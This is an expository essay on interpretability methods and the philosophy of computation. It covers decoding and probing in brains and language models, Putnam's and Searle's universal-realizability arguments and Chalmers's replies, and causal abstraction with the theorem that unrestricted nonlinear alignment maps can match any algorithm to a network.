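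This seems right as a point about definitions. If insects strip a tree's leaves in a wet year, the ring will be narrow, and a scientist may wrongly take it for a sign of drought. Only the scientist has made a mistake, because the tree did nothing that depended on there having been a drought. A system that acts on a state as if something were the case can be wrong. Harding's correction experiment is still worth running, because it can explain a particular failure, which an ablation on successful cases can't.

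Herrmann and Levinstein also have evidence that a decoder may find something other than truth. In earlier work, they tested probes that others had trained to detect true statements. Accuracy was above 80 per cent on a set of common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes must have relied on something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

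### The dispute over decoding brains

Neuroscientists decode brain activity in much the same way. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, which typically contain tens of thousands of neurons each. An analyst records the pattern across many voxels while people look at pictures, then trains a linear classifier to predict from the pattern which kind of picture they saw.

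In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, which holds that if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* describes a stronger assumption behind some work on language models, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

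The case for the dictum starts from the idea that a brain has to decode its own signals. Neurons plausibly do this by computing a weighted sum of many inputs, as a linear classifier does. Information the classifier can decode should therefore be in a format the brain can use.

Ritchie and colleagues reject the last step. A linear classifier will exploit any difference between conditions, including those caused by how the scanner samples the tissue. In one study they cite, a classifier identified the motion people saw with 86 per cent accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and with 65 per cent accuracy from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, but fewer than half of those in V1 do, so ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy puts them in the wrong order. Failures to decode also mislead, as when researchers could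 not use fMRI to decode whose face a monkey saw from an area whose individual neurons clearly distinguish faces.

High decoding accuracy in an early area may also mean only that the area is close to the input. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that classifiers were best at identifying which individual picture a person saw when given activity from early visual cortex, reaching 80 per cent accuracy in two participants. Activity there closely follows the details of the image, whether or not the person needs them.

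If the brain uses decodable information, that information should help predict behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for places in the brain where it does. They used brain scans of 15 people who saw 92 pictures of objects while doing an unrelated task. For each sorting task, such as animate versus inanimate, 50 other people sorted the same pictures as fast as they could.

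Grootswagers and colleagues trained a classifier on the pattern around each voxel and measured how far each picture lay from the classifier's boundary between the two categories. A picture far from the boundary is a clear case, so people should sort it faster if their brains apply a similar boundary. The researchers repeated the analysis on a second set of scans, with 118 pictures and larger voxels.

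| Categories | Voxels where decodable | Voxels that predicted response times, first category | Voxels that predicted response times, second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate, inanimate | 11,745 | 6,410 | 0 |
| Human, animal | 4,863 | 0 | 0 |
| Face, body | 10,661 | 226 | 0 |
| Animate, inanimate (second set) | 8,824 | 2,015 | 0 |
| Food, not food (second set) | 1,092 | 0 | 154 |

Researchers could decode whether an object was animate from activity all along the ventral stream, the visual pathway most involved in recognising objects. Only some of those places had activity that predicted how fast people sorted the animate objects, and the share that did was highest in the later areas. For three other pairs of categories, no voxels allowed significant decoding.

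The zeros don't establish that the brain ignores the information. People easily told humans from animals, so their brains must have used something to do it, but no voxel predicted their response times. The method evidently misses some real uses. A positive result doesn't prove use either, because a region can predict behaviour merely by varying with the region that drives it. Grootswagers and colleagues say that their correlations don't imply a causal link. Their preprint was titled *Finding decodable information that is read out in behaviour*, and the published title replaces "is" with "can be".

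Ritchie and colleagues would accept such results as better evidence than decoding accuracy, because distances from the classifier's decision boundary fit a psychological model of how people decide. But they don't think the existing results are enough to establish what the brain represents.

### Could the next area read it?

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, defend linear decoding more modestly. A single neuron can plausibly compute a weighted sum, so a linear decoder shows what a downstream neuron might extract. They acknowledge that researchers who call the result an "explicit representation" tacitly assume that downstream neurons use it.

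Even the modest version requires the neuron to receive what the decoder receives. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) doubt that it does. A classifier often combines voxels from the whole of V1, but a neuron in V2, the next area, gets its input from only a small region of V1. The classifier also relies on blood oxygen levels, whereas neurons might communicate through the exact timing of their signals, which fMRI can't detect.

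The receiver of information in brain activity can be the experimenter or the cortex itself. For example, neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in V1, so a scientist can read an object's location from a map of the activity. But other brain areas have no access to how close together two neurons are. Some patients have normal-looking maps of this kind but are poor at judging where things are.

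A better test is to follow a signal from one area to the next. De-Wit and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, at the same time. Signals from V1 to V4 used high frequencies, and signals coming back used low ones. When the researchers induced high-frequency activity in V1, activity in V4 increased. This result is evidence about what V4 responds to, as well as what an experimenter can find in V1.

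The modest defence works better for artificial networks, because a probe on a transformer's residual stream receives the same numbers as the next layer. But the layer need not use all the information in them, as the idle unit shows, so an analyst still has to examine the weights or intervene to find out what it does use.

The system that uses a state can also be part of a person's brain rather than the person as a whole. In *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible*, analysts could tell from activity in parts of the brain whether a hidden picture showed a face or a tool, although the viewers could not consciously identify it. *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition*, however, found that in most of the cortical areas it examined, the category was decodable only when people recognised the object. When a decoder outperforms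 the viewer, another part of the viewer's brain may still be using the information.

### Whether an internal user is enough

de-Wit and colleagues conclude that there is no objective information, because information always depends on a receiver. Their example is a thermostat that sends a current along a wire to a heater. One heater might stay on for as long as the current flows. Another might switch between on and off at each pulse. The same current then carries different information, depending on the heater.

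But the heater only has to respond to the current, not understand it, and how it responds is a fact about the heater. So depending on a receiver inside the system is different from depending on an outside observer. Searle objects that talk of such inner readers assumes a homunculus, a little person in the head who interprets the signals, but this example doesn't need one.

Identifying a state's internal user can settle a question that interchange interventions left open. In the three-unit network, swapping the difference between units 2 and 3 gave the results we would expect if the network added a stored $i+j$ to $k$. Harding requires probes to be plausible stand-ins for the rest of the system, which here reads only unit 2, so a probe that subtracts unit 3 does not qualify. A linear probe on unit 2 alone explains only two-thirds of the variation in $i+j$ but decodes the total exactly. The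 swap worked because it gave unit 2 the right new total.

This is harder in a large model, where later layers read thousands of directions and combine them nonlinearly. Even in the small network, the output unit's wiring doesn't fully determine what the state represents. Suppose the network's task were to estimate $i+j$ from a signal that $k$ had contaminated. The same unit, with the same weights, would then hold a noisy estimate of $i+j$. The output unit responds the same way in both cases, but on Millikan's and Shea's accounts, what a state represents depends on what counts as success.

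For Shea, selection or learning determines what counts as success, so an analyst can't choose it. A language model's history makes this standard less clear, because the model first learns to predict text, then goes through further training with different goals, and people use it for tasks that none of its training targeted. Harding instead stipulates the task, partly to avoid the question of whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. Harding also holds that the strength of evidence needed before we speak of representation depends on what we want to explain.

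Herrmann and Levinstein give the outside interpreter a larger role. They want a belief-like state to be useful to us as well as to play the right part in the model, and they say their reason for requiring a common format across subjects is pragmatic. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, they would grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single internal representation of truth that we could usefully look for.

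When another part of the system uses a state, no one needs to read the state for it to represent something, but this does not determine what the whole system is supposed to achieve. Training can determine that for a network whose developers optimised it for one goal. Geiger and colleagues chose the three-unit network's weights by hand, so it has no training history, and the total is the right answer only because they said the network adds three numbers.

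## Whether every physical object runs every program

Infinitely many algorithms fit the three-unit network because an analyst can divide up its activations in infinitely many ways. Around 1990 Searle and another philosopher, Hilary Putnam, argued that the same is true of ordinary objects. If they are right, a rock runs every program that a computer or a brain runs, and saying that something computes means very little.

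### The simple mapping account

A program is abstract, so we need an account of what a physical system has to be like to implement it, which means to carry it out. Putnam proposed the simplest one in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, it has two conditions:

- We can pair physical states of the system with the states of the computation.
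- If the computation goes from state $S_1$ to state $S_2$, then whenever the system is in a physical state paired with $S_1$, it goes next into one paired with $S_2$.

A physical system usually has infinitely many possible states, so many of them have to share one computational state. In a computer chip, for example, every voltage within a certain range might count as a 1. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes that the account is attractive because it needs only the well-understood idea of a structure-preserving map and works for many kinds of computational model. But the account doesn't limit which physical states we may group together, and Putnam later used this to argue that it would count every physical object as running every program.

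### Putnam's construction

A rock warming in the morning sun has the complete physical states $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$ at four successive moments. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each. The one in this example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them.

We can define a physical state $a$ as "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and a physical state $b$ as "$s_2$ or $s_4$", even though nothing in the rock alternates. The rock then goes through $a$, $b$, $a$, $b$. State $a$ is always followed by $b$, and $b$ is followed by $a$ except at the end of the sequence, where there is no next state. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements the automaton.

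The same four states fit other automata if we group them differently.

| Automaton's table | Its run | Counts as A | Counts as B | Counts as C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→B, B→A | A, B, A, B | $s_1$, $s_3$ | $s_2$, $s_4$ | |
| A→B, B→C, C→A | A, B, C, A | $s_1$, $s_4$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
| A→B, B→B | A, B, B, B | $s_1$ | $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ | |

The recipe works for any automaton and any length of run. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used it to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. An open system, such as a rock, is one that its surroundings can affect.

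The proof rests on two assumptions about physics. One is that the system is never in the same total state twice. If $s_4$ were the same state as $s_1$, it could not count as B while $s_1$ counted as A. Putnam defended this assumption by pointing out that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every such system. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that signals from different sources might sometimes cancel out, but accepts the assumption because the theorem would be striking even if it covered only non-repeating systems.

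Putnam's other assumption is that physical fields change continuously. He used it to argue that the rock being in state $a$ *causes* it to go into state $b$, since someone with perfect knowledge of the rock and its surroundings could work out what it would do next.

Putnam accepted that the full result does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock, for example, doesn't respond to typed input. But he argued that any system that gives the right outputs for its inputs implements *every* automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of two automata that receive numbers. One always outputs 0, and the other works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 in either case. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first also implements the second, so there is no further fact about which algorithm a system uses to produce its behaviour.

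### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in 1990. As he understood the textbook definition, a computer is anything whose states we can treat as 0s and 1s that change according to a program. The same program could therefore run on silicon chips, water pipes or trained pigeons. But Searle argued that if the material doesn't matter, the definition excludes nothing. He wrote that the wall behind him was "right now implementing the Wordstar program", a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements.

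Searle called this universal realizability. He also concluded from the textbook definition that a physical state is a symbol only relative to an observer, and he thought this second consequence was worse.

Searle gave no proof that the pattern exists, but Copeland (1996) supplied one in *What is computation?*. He starts with a record of what each register, a small unit of memory, holds at every step while a real computer runs WordStar. He then divides the wall's history into as many intervals as the computer took steps, and chooses a distinguishable part of the wall to stand for each register. In each interval, he labels that part with whatever the register held at the corresponding step. The wall has to be big enough to have the required number of parts, and different parts may stand for the same register at different times.

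If every physical object ran every program, Shagrir (2022) writes in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, a rock would already be running the fast and slow algorithms for every problem, even though computer scientists work hard to find faster ones. It would also follow that rocks have minds, if running the right program were enough for having one. Putnam and Searle did not believe that rocks think, so they took the result as a reason to reject theories on which having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

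Shagrir separates two premises in the argument. The first is that we can map every object's states onto every program, and the second is that such a mapping is enough for the object to implement the program. Most critics deny the second.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers argues that whether a system implements a program depends on what the system would do as well as what it does. If the program goes from state A to state B, then any physical state that counts as A must lead to one that counts as B, however the system reached it.

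The rock fails this condition even for the states it goes through, because its state alone does not determine the next one. It warms from $s_1$ to $s_2$ because the sun is rising, but at the same temperature in the evening, it would cool. Putnam's argument from continuity doesn't help, because the person with perfect knowledge needs to know the rock's surroundings during the next interval as well as the present one.

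The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions an automaton doesn't use in a run. Suppose the alternating automaton has two more states, C and D, which lead to each other. A run that starts at A never reaches them, so Putnam's recipe pairs no state of the rock with C or D. The recipe reproduces a trace, the sequence of states in one run, but the automaton also includes what would happen from every other starting point. Recorded activations are also a trace.

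In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending only the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a program. Chalmers had already granted something close to this, so they disagree about whether implementing a program also depends on the transitions that a run doesn't use. There is some reason to think it doesn't, because disconnecting a part that a computer doesn't need on a particular run changes nothing that happens on that run, yet on Chalmers's account the computer may no longer be implementing the program.

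Chalmers discusses Tim Maudlin's version of this objection, which concerns consciousness. It seems odd that a person's experience could depend on connections that are inactive at the time. Chalmers leaves that question for another occasion, but holds that such unused possibilities are part of a system's computational organisation. This seems right for implementation. A video of a calculator shows the same digits in the same order as the calculator did, but it doesn't calculate, because it would show those digits whatever keys we pressed.

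### Clocks, dials and recorders

Chalmers then shows that a rock would meet the new condition if it contained a clock and a dial. A clock here is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone sets. We can then label each state of the rock by the clock's state and the dial's position.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
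|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial were at 2 and the clock at 1, the rock would be in a state that counts as C and would next enter one that counts as D. So every state of the automaton now has a physical counterpart, and every transition is reliable. The last clock reading would have no successor, but a clock that never stops has no last reading. Every system with such a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

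Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so the state table is just a few fixed sequences that end in loops, and a clock and a dial already have that much structure.

Inputs make branching possible. Consider an automaton that keeps track of whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s. A 1 switches its state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. A clock can't implement this automaton, because it moves from its first reading to its second whatever the input, and the second reading can't count as both "even" and "odd". But a system that keeps a list of all its inputs is in a different physical state for every possible list:

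| Inputs recorded so far | Counts as |
|---|---|
| None | Even |
| 0 | Even |
| 1 | Odd |
| 1, 0 | Odd |
| 1, 1 | Even |

We can label the lists for any other automaton in the same way, and use a dial for any states that no list reaches. A system with a recorder and a dial therefore implements every automaton that matches its outputs. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would implement the prime tester once it had a recorder and a dial. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, but says we seem to have to accept it for this type of automaton.

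The recorder passes because different inputs always produce different states. An unlimited probe can decode any grammatical property from BERT for the same reason.

One remedy is to require that the recorder affect the system's outputs. In 1996 Chalmers doubted that this would work, because the prime tester's calculations don't affect its output either. Shagrir reports that Chalmers added the requirement in 2012.

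### Separate parts for separate variables

In 1996 Chalmers instead switched to a different type of automaton, the combinatorial state automaton. Each of its states is a list of values, and its table gives a rule for updating each value from the whole list. To implement the automaton, a system must have a separate physical region for each value, and the transitions must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur in the actual run.

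A small example shows how much harder this is. Suppose the automaton has two values, X and Y, each 0 or 1. At each step, the new X is the old Y, and the new Y is 1 if the old X and Y differed and 0 if they were the same. Starting from (0, 1), it goes to (1, 1), then (1, 0), then back to (0, 1). We let the left half of the rock stand for X and the right half for Y, and label the states of each half to match this sequence.

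| Moment | Left half counts as X = | Right half counts as Y = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The labels match the run. Now suppose we perform what amounts to an interchange intervention, putting the left half in its state from moment 1 and the right half in its state from moment 3. These states count as X = 0 and Y = 0, and by the automaton's rules both values should stay at 0. But if each half carries on as before, the left half goes into its state from moment 2 and the right half into its state from moment 4. Those states count as X = 1 and Y = 1, so the rock no longer follows the automaton's rules.

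Giving each half its own recorder doesn't help, because the next state of the left half still wouldn't depend on the right half. A system must also respond correctly to every combination of values, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. This automaton has four, three of which occur in the run. An automaton with 100 two-valued parts has about $10^{30}$.

Chalmers concedes that one kind of false implementation is still possible. Suppose a system has three parts, which hold the strings $a$, $b$ and $c$, and receives an input $I$. At each step, every part replaces its string with the combined string $abcI$. Every part then contains a complete record of the previous state, even if we assembled that state from parts of different runs, so we can always give that part the label that the automaton requires.

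But the strings become at least three times as long at every step. After 100 steps they are at least $5 \times 10^{47}$ times their original length, and the system would soon be larger than the known universe. Chalmers argues that any system that passes in this "blind" way would grow like this, so no real rock or wall could do it. He still thinks that such a system, if it could exist, would not really implement the automaton. Requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition might fix this, but he leaves open how to define "uniform".

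Without the requirement that parts occupy separate regions, a "part" could be any grouping of the system's total states, and Chalmers shows that the combinatorial automaton would then be as easy to implement as an ordinary one. The requirement also rules out the puzzling description of the three-unit network, in which the difference between units 2 and 3 stood for $i+j$ and unit 3 stood for $k$. The difference and the value of unit 3 don't occupy separate regions, because both depend on unit 3.

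However, the requirement may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a variable around in memory as space becomes free, and Chalmers doesn't want to deny that the computer implements its program. Interpretability researchers also drop the requirement when they treat a mixture of units as a variable, and a recent theorem about neural networks relies on dropping it.

Shagrir thinks Chalmers's tighter conditions are enough to block the result for rocks and walls, since nobody has produced a new proof that satisfies them. Other critics want further limits on which physical states can count as the same. On any of these accounts, a rock still implements some very simple automata, such as one with a single state. Shagrir considers this harmless, because it doesn't make a rock equivalent to a laptop.

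### Mappings made after the fact

Copeland objects to how Searle's mapping is made. In the proof about the wall, the real computer does all the computing, and the labels on the wall are copied from its record. Normally, we fix in advance which physical states count as which symbols, and can then learn something new by watching the machine. Nobody could use the wall to find out what WordStar will display next, because we can't label the wall's next state until another computer has worked out the answer. The labels also cover only the recorded interval.

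Copeland therefore requires that the labels not be constructed after the fact, and that they correctly describe what the machine would have done in other circumstances. The warming rock fails both. We chose the groups by copying out the automaton's run, and they provide no information about what would have happened on a cloudy day.

In *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998), Scheutz argues that these requirements are still too weak. He divides an open system's history into intervals. Whatever happens at the system's boundary during an interval counts as the automaton's next input, and whatever happens inside counts as the state that the automaton's table gives for that input. He says that this rule is not after the fact, because it covers every possible input from the start, and that the system meets the second requirement vacuously, because the labels exist only for the inputs it actually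 receives.

Neither point is very convincing. To apply the labels, someone has to look up each new state in the automaton's table, so the table still does the computing. And if the labels don't cover other inputs, they can't show that the system would have responded to those inputs correctly. Scheutz concludes only that we need a better theory of implementation, not that walls run WordStar.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's robust mapping account, proposed in 2024, gives a more precise reason for rejecting such labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires every physical state that counts as A to be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as A itself. The rock's temperature is too informative, because it shows whether the rock is in its first A or its second, which can't be determined from knowing only that the automaton is in A. By the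 same reasoning, the clock and the recorder should fail, because each of their states shows how far the run has gone.

Philosophers have not settled on one of these accounts. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, say it is still debated what makes two physical processes carry out the same algorithm. But most of the replies require more than a mapping onto a single run, which is all that Putnam's construction and Searle's wall provide.

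In the same 1990 paper, Searle wrote that a tighter definition of computation could probably block universal realizability, and mentioned unpublished work that emphasised causal relations among a program's states and the ability to program and control a machine. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (Zenil, 2013) later developed a definition based on programmability, which measures how far a system's behaviour changes in response to outside stimuli. Searle had argued that such restrictions were "no help", because even under a tighter definition a physical state would count as a symbol only if someone treated it as one.

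## Whether every network can be matched to every algorithm

Most replies to Putnam and Searle require a system to respond correctly even to states that never occur in the actual run. This is hard to test on a rock, but an analyst can set any unit of a neural network to any value and observe the result. Interpretability researchers have used such tests to define implementation, and they call this definition causal abstraction. A theorem from 2025 shows that the definition excludes very little unless something limits how an analyst may re-describe the activations.

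### Matching a network to a circuit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains causal abstraction with a task from psychology. A child or a chimpanzee sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise.

One algorithm for this task is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. Gate $B_1$ compares the first pair, gate $B_2$ compares the second pair, and gate $C$ compares $B_1$ with $B_2$.

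They also give a small network that does the task. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

Both units are 0 if the pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. The remaining layers compute

$$\text{output} = \max\big(0,\; |p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big).$$

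If both pairs match, the output is 0. If both differ, the subtraction gives −1.98, which the last step turns into 0. If only one differs, the output is 0.01. So an output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no.

We compare the network with the circuit by assigning each of the circuit's variables its own group of units and a rule for translating those units' values into a value of the variable.

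| Circuit variable | Units | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | $h_1$, $h_2$ | 1 if the units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $B_2$ | $h_3$, $h_4$ | 1 if the units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| $C$ | Output | 1 if the output is 0, otherwise 0 |

We can now do the same interchange in the circuit and the network. Only the first pair matches on the input (0, 0, 0, 1), and only the second matches on (1, 0, 0, 0), so the answer is no for both. If we run the circuit on the first input but take $B_1$ from the second, both $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 0, so the answer becomes yes. In the network, the swap changes the first hidden layer from (0, 0, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 0, 1). Both $p$ and $q$ are then 1 and the output is 0, which means yes, as in the circuit.

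The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way under every permitted intervention. Let $i$ be an intervention on the network, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ the translation from network states to algorithm states. The requirement is

$$\tau(\text{network run with } i) = \text{algorithm run with } \omega(i).$$

Researchers call the abstraction constructive if each variable has its own separate group of units. Under this strict definition, a network can fail to match an algorithm. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested two networks trained to judge logical relations between sentences. A network based on BERT, which was right on 88 per cent of difficult test examples, partly matched the structure of a logical algorithm. An older type of network, which was right on 46 per cent, didn't match it at all.

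### Why analysts rotate the activations

Trained networks seldom give each variable its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that determines whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights turn the input through 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

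A positive output means yes. The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs separately and then checks both. If we run it on (0, 1) but take the first stored value from (1, 1), the output should be yes. But making the same replacement with $h_1$ in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means no.

If the analyst first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first of them turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the output is 0.08, which means yes. Both tests use the same network, but the first used the wrong axes.

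An alignment map is a reversible function that expresses a network's activations in new coordinates. The analyst applies the map to the activations from two runs, replaces some of the coordinates in one with those from the other, reverses the map, and runs the remaining layers on the result.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation. The analyst chooses an algorithm and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines the answer that should follow a swap. The analyst performs the swap in the network and uses gradient descent to make this answer more likely, adjusting the rotation but keeping the network's weights fixed. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

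The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. In a network trained on the two-pair task, DAS reached 100 per cent for the circuit, although no assignment of whole units to variables had worked.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also got 100 per cent with a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word, and the algorithm stores whether the word in the first sentence entails the word in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split this apparent relation into separate representations of the two words, which they could not do in the two-pair network. The language model may therefore have stored only the words, despite the perfect score.

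Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second circuit for the two-pair task to show how far re-description can go. One gate, $D_1$, compares the first pair, but nothing uses its result. Another gate, $D_2$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. $D_1$ is idle, like the idle unit in the three-unit network. An analyst can still define $B_1$ as $D_1$, and $B_2$ as whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$. This re-description loses no information, and under it the circuit matches the original one.

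The interventions become much stranger, though. To set $B_1$ to 0, the analyst must fix $D_1$ at 0 and replace $D_2$'s rule with one that checks whether the second pair differs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where a system represents each variable.

### The theorem

A rotation is a very limited kind of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

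- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite strings of text.
- No layer produces the same activation for two different inputs.
- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation makes the rest of the network clearly prefer that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own number, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
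- The network does the task correctly.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The theorem covers interchanges that use values from real inputs or from earlier interchanges, the kind analysts normally perform.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activation. Some language models can't produce every token, which violates the third assumption, but this seems rare in practice. The hand-built network for the two-pair task violates the second assumption, because its first hidden layer is all zeros for both (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0).

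The proof constructs the map. Suppose another network keeps all 16 possible inputs to the two-pair task distinct, and the algorithm stores only whether the first pair matches.

1. Number the inputs from 1 to 16. Let the map turn the activation for input $n$ into the list $(n, n, \dots, n)$. Assign the first coordinate to the stored variable, and use a table to look up whether the first pair matches in input $n$.
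2. Consider a swap. Input 2 is (0, 0, 0, 1) and input 12 is (1, 0, 1, 1). Taking the first coordinate from input 2 during a run on input 12 gives $(2, 12, \dots, 12)$. According to the algorithm, the answer should be yes, because the first pair matches in input 2 and the second pair matches in input 12.
3. No input produces this mixed list, so nothing yet determines which activation it should turn back into. Choose an unused activation from which the remaining layers answer yes.
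4. Do the same for all 240 mixed lists, using a different activation each time.

There are always enough activations to cover the inputs and swaps. If one answer clearly scores highest at some activation, a small enough change to that activation won't alter the answer, so each answer has a whole region of activations that produce it. Such a region contains uncountably many points, while there are only countably many inputs and swaps. For algorithms with several steps, the full proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

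The resulting map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap. The network contributes only a distinct activation for each input and some way of producing each answer, so any algorithm can be matched to it. The counterfactual tests that Chalmers used against Putnam don't rule out such matches, because an unrestricted map doesn't have to keep the variables in separate physical regions.

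Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can push activations outside their normal range, but requiring swapped activations to stay close to normal ones would not block the proof. If the network answers yes on at least one input, it also answers yes for all activations close enough to that input's activation, so we could choose unused activations for the proof as close to it as we like.

### Training the maps

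The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that it can be found. Sutter, Minder and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with linear maps, which in their experiments were rotations or reflections.

The first task was a version of the two-pair task with each object represented by a list of four numbers. A small network with three hidden layers was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With a linear map, the score for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, which might suggest that the comparisons were no longer stored there in a simple form. With a nonlinear map, the score was nearly perfect at every layer. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 per cent in its best run.

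For their second task, Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task, which Makelov and colleagues had used with GPT-2, is to name the person who receives something. The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. With a nonlinear map, the score was 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though only the two largest models learn the task during training.

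Simpler maps worked only after more training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only later in training. The linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

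A network that can't do a task can still match an algorithm that can, although the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network does the task. Interchange-intervention accuracy leaves out runs without a swap, where the map and its reverse cancel out and the network gives its usual wrong answer. In runs with a swap, a powerful map can in effect do the task itself, by working out the right answer from what the activations record about the input and then producing an activation that leads the remaining layers to that answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that this happened to some extent even with linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

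The most direct evidence that nonlinear maps can match a network to an algorithm it does not use comes from networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compare three pairs of objects and answer yes if the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm stores whether the first and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and last pairs both match. Another stores whether the middle pair matches, and whether at least one of the other pairs does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's results in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's.

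| Network trained to use | Linear map, first algorithm | Linear map, second algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First algorithm | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Second algorithm | About 65% | About 100% | About 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, and the nonlinear map could not tell them apart.

### How hard the maps were to find

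Geiger, Harding and Icard describe these experiments differently. They write that Sutter, Minder and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. If they are right, the theorem would matter less in practice, since analysts would rarely find a spurious match.

One algorithm for the two-pair task fits that description. It copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. Its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, no better than guessing. The nonlinear map scored at most 55 per cent on its own training examples when there were 1.28 million of them, but over 99 per cent when there were only 1,000. The map could memorise a small sample, but it probably had too little capacity to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

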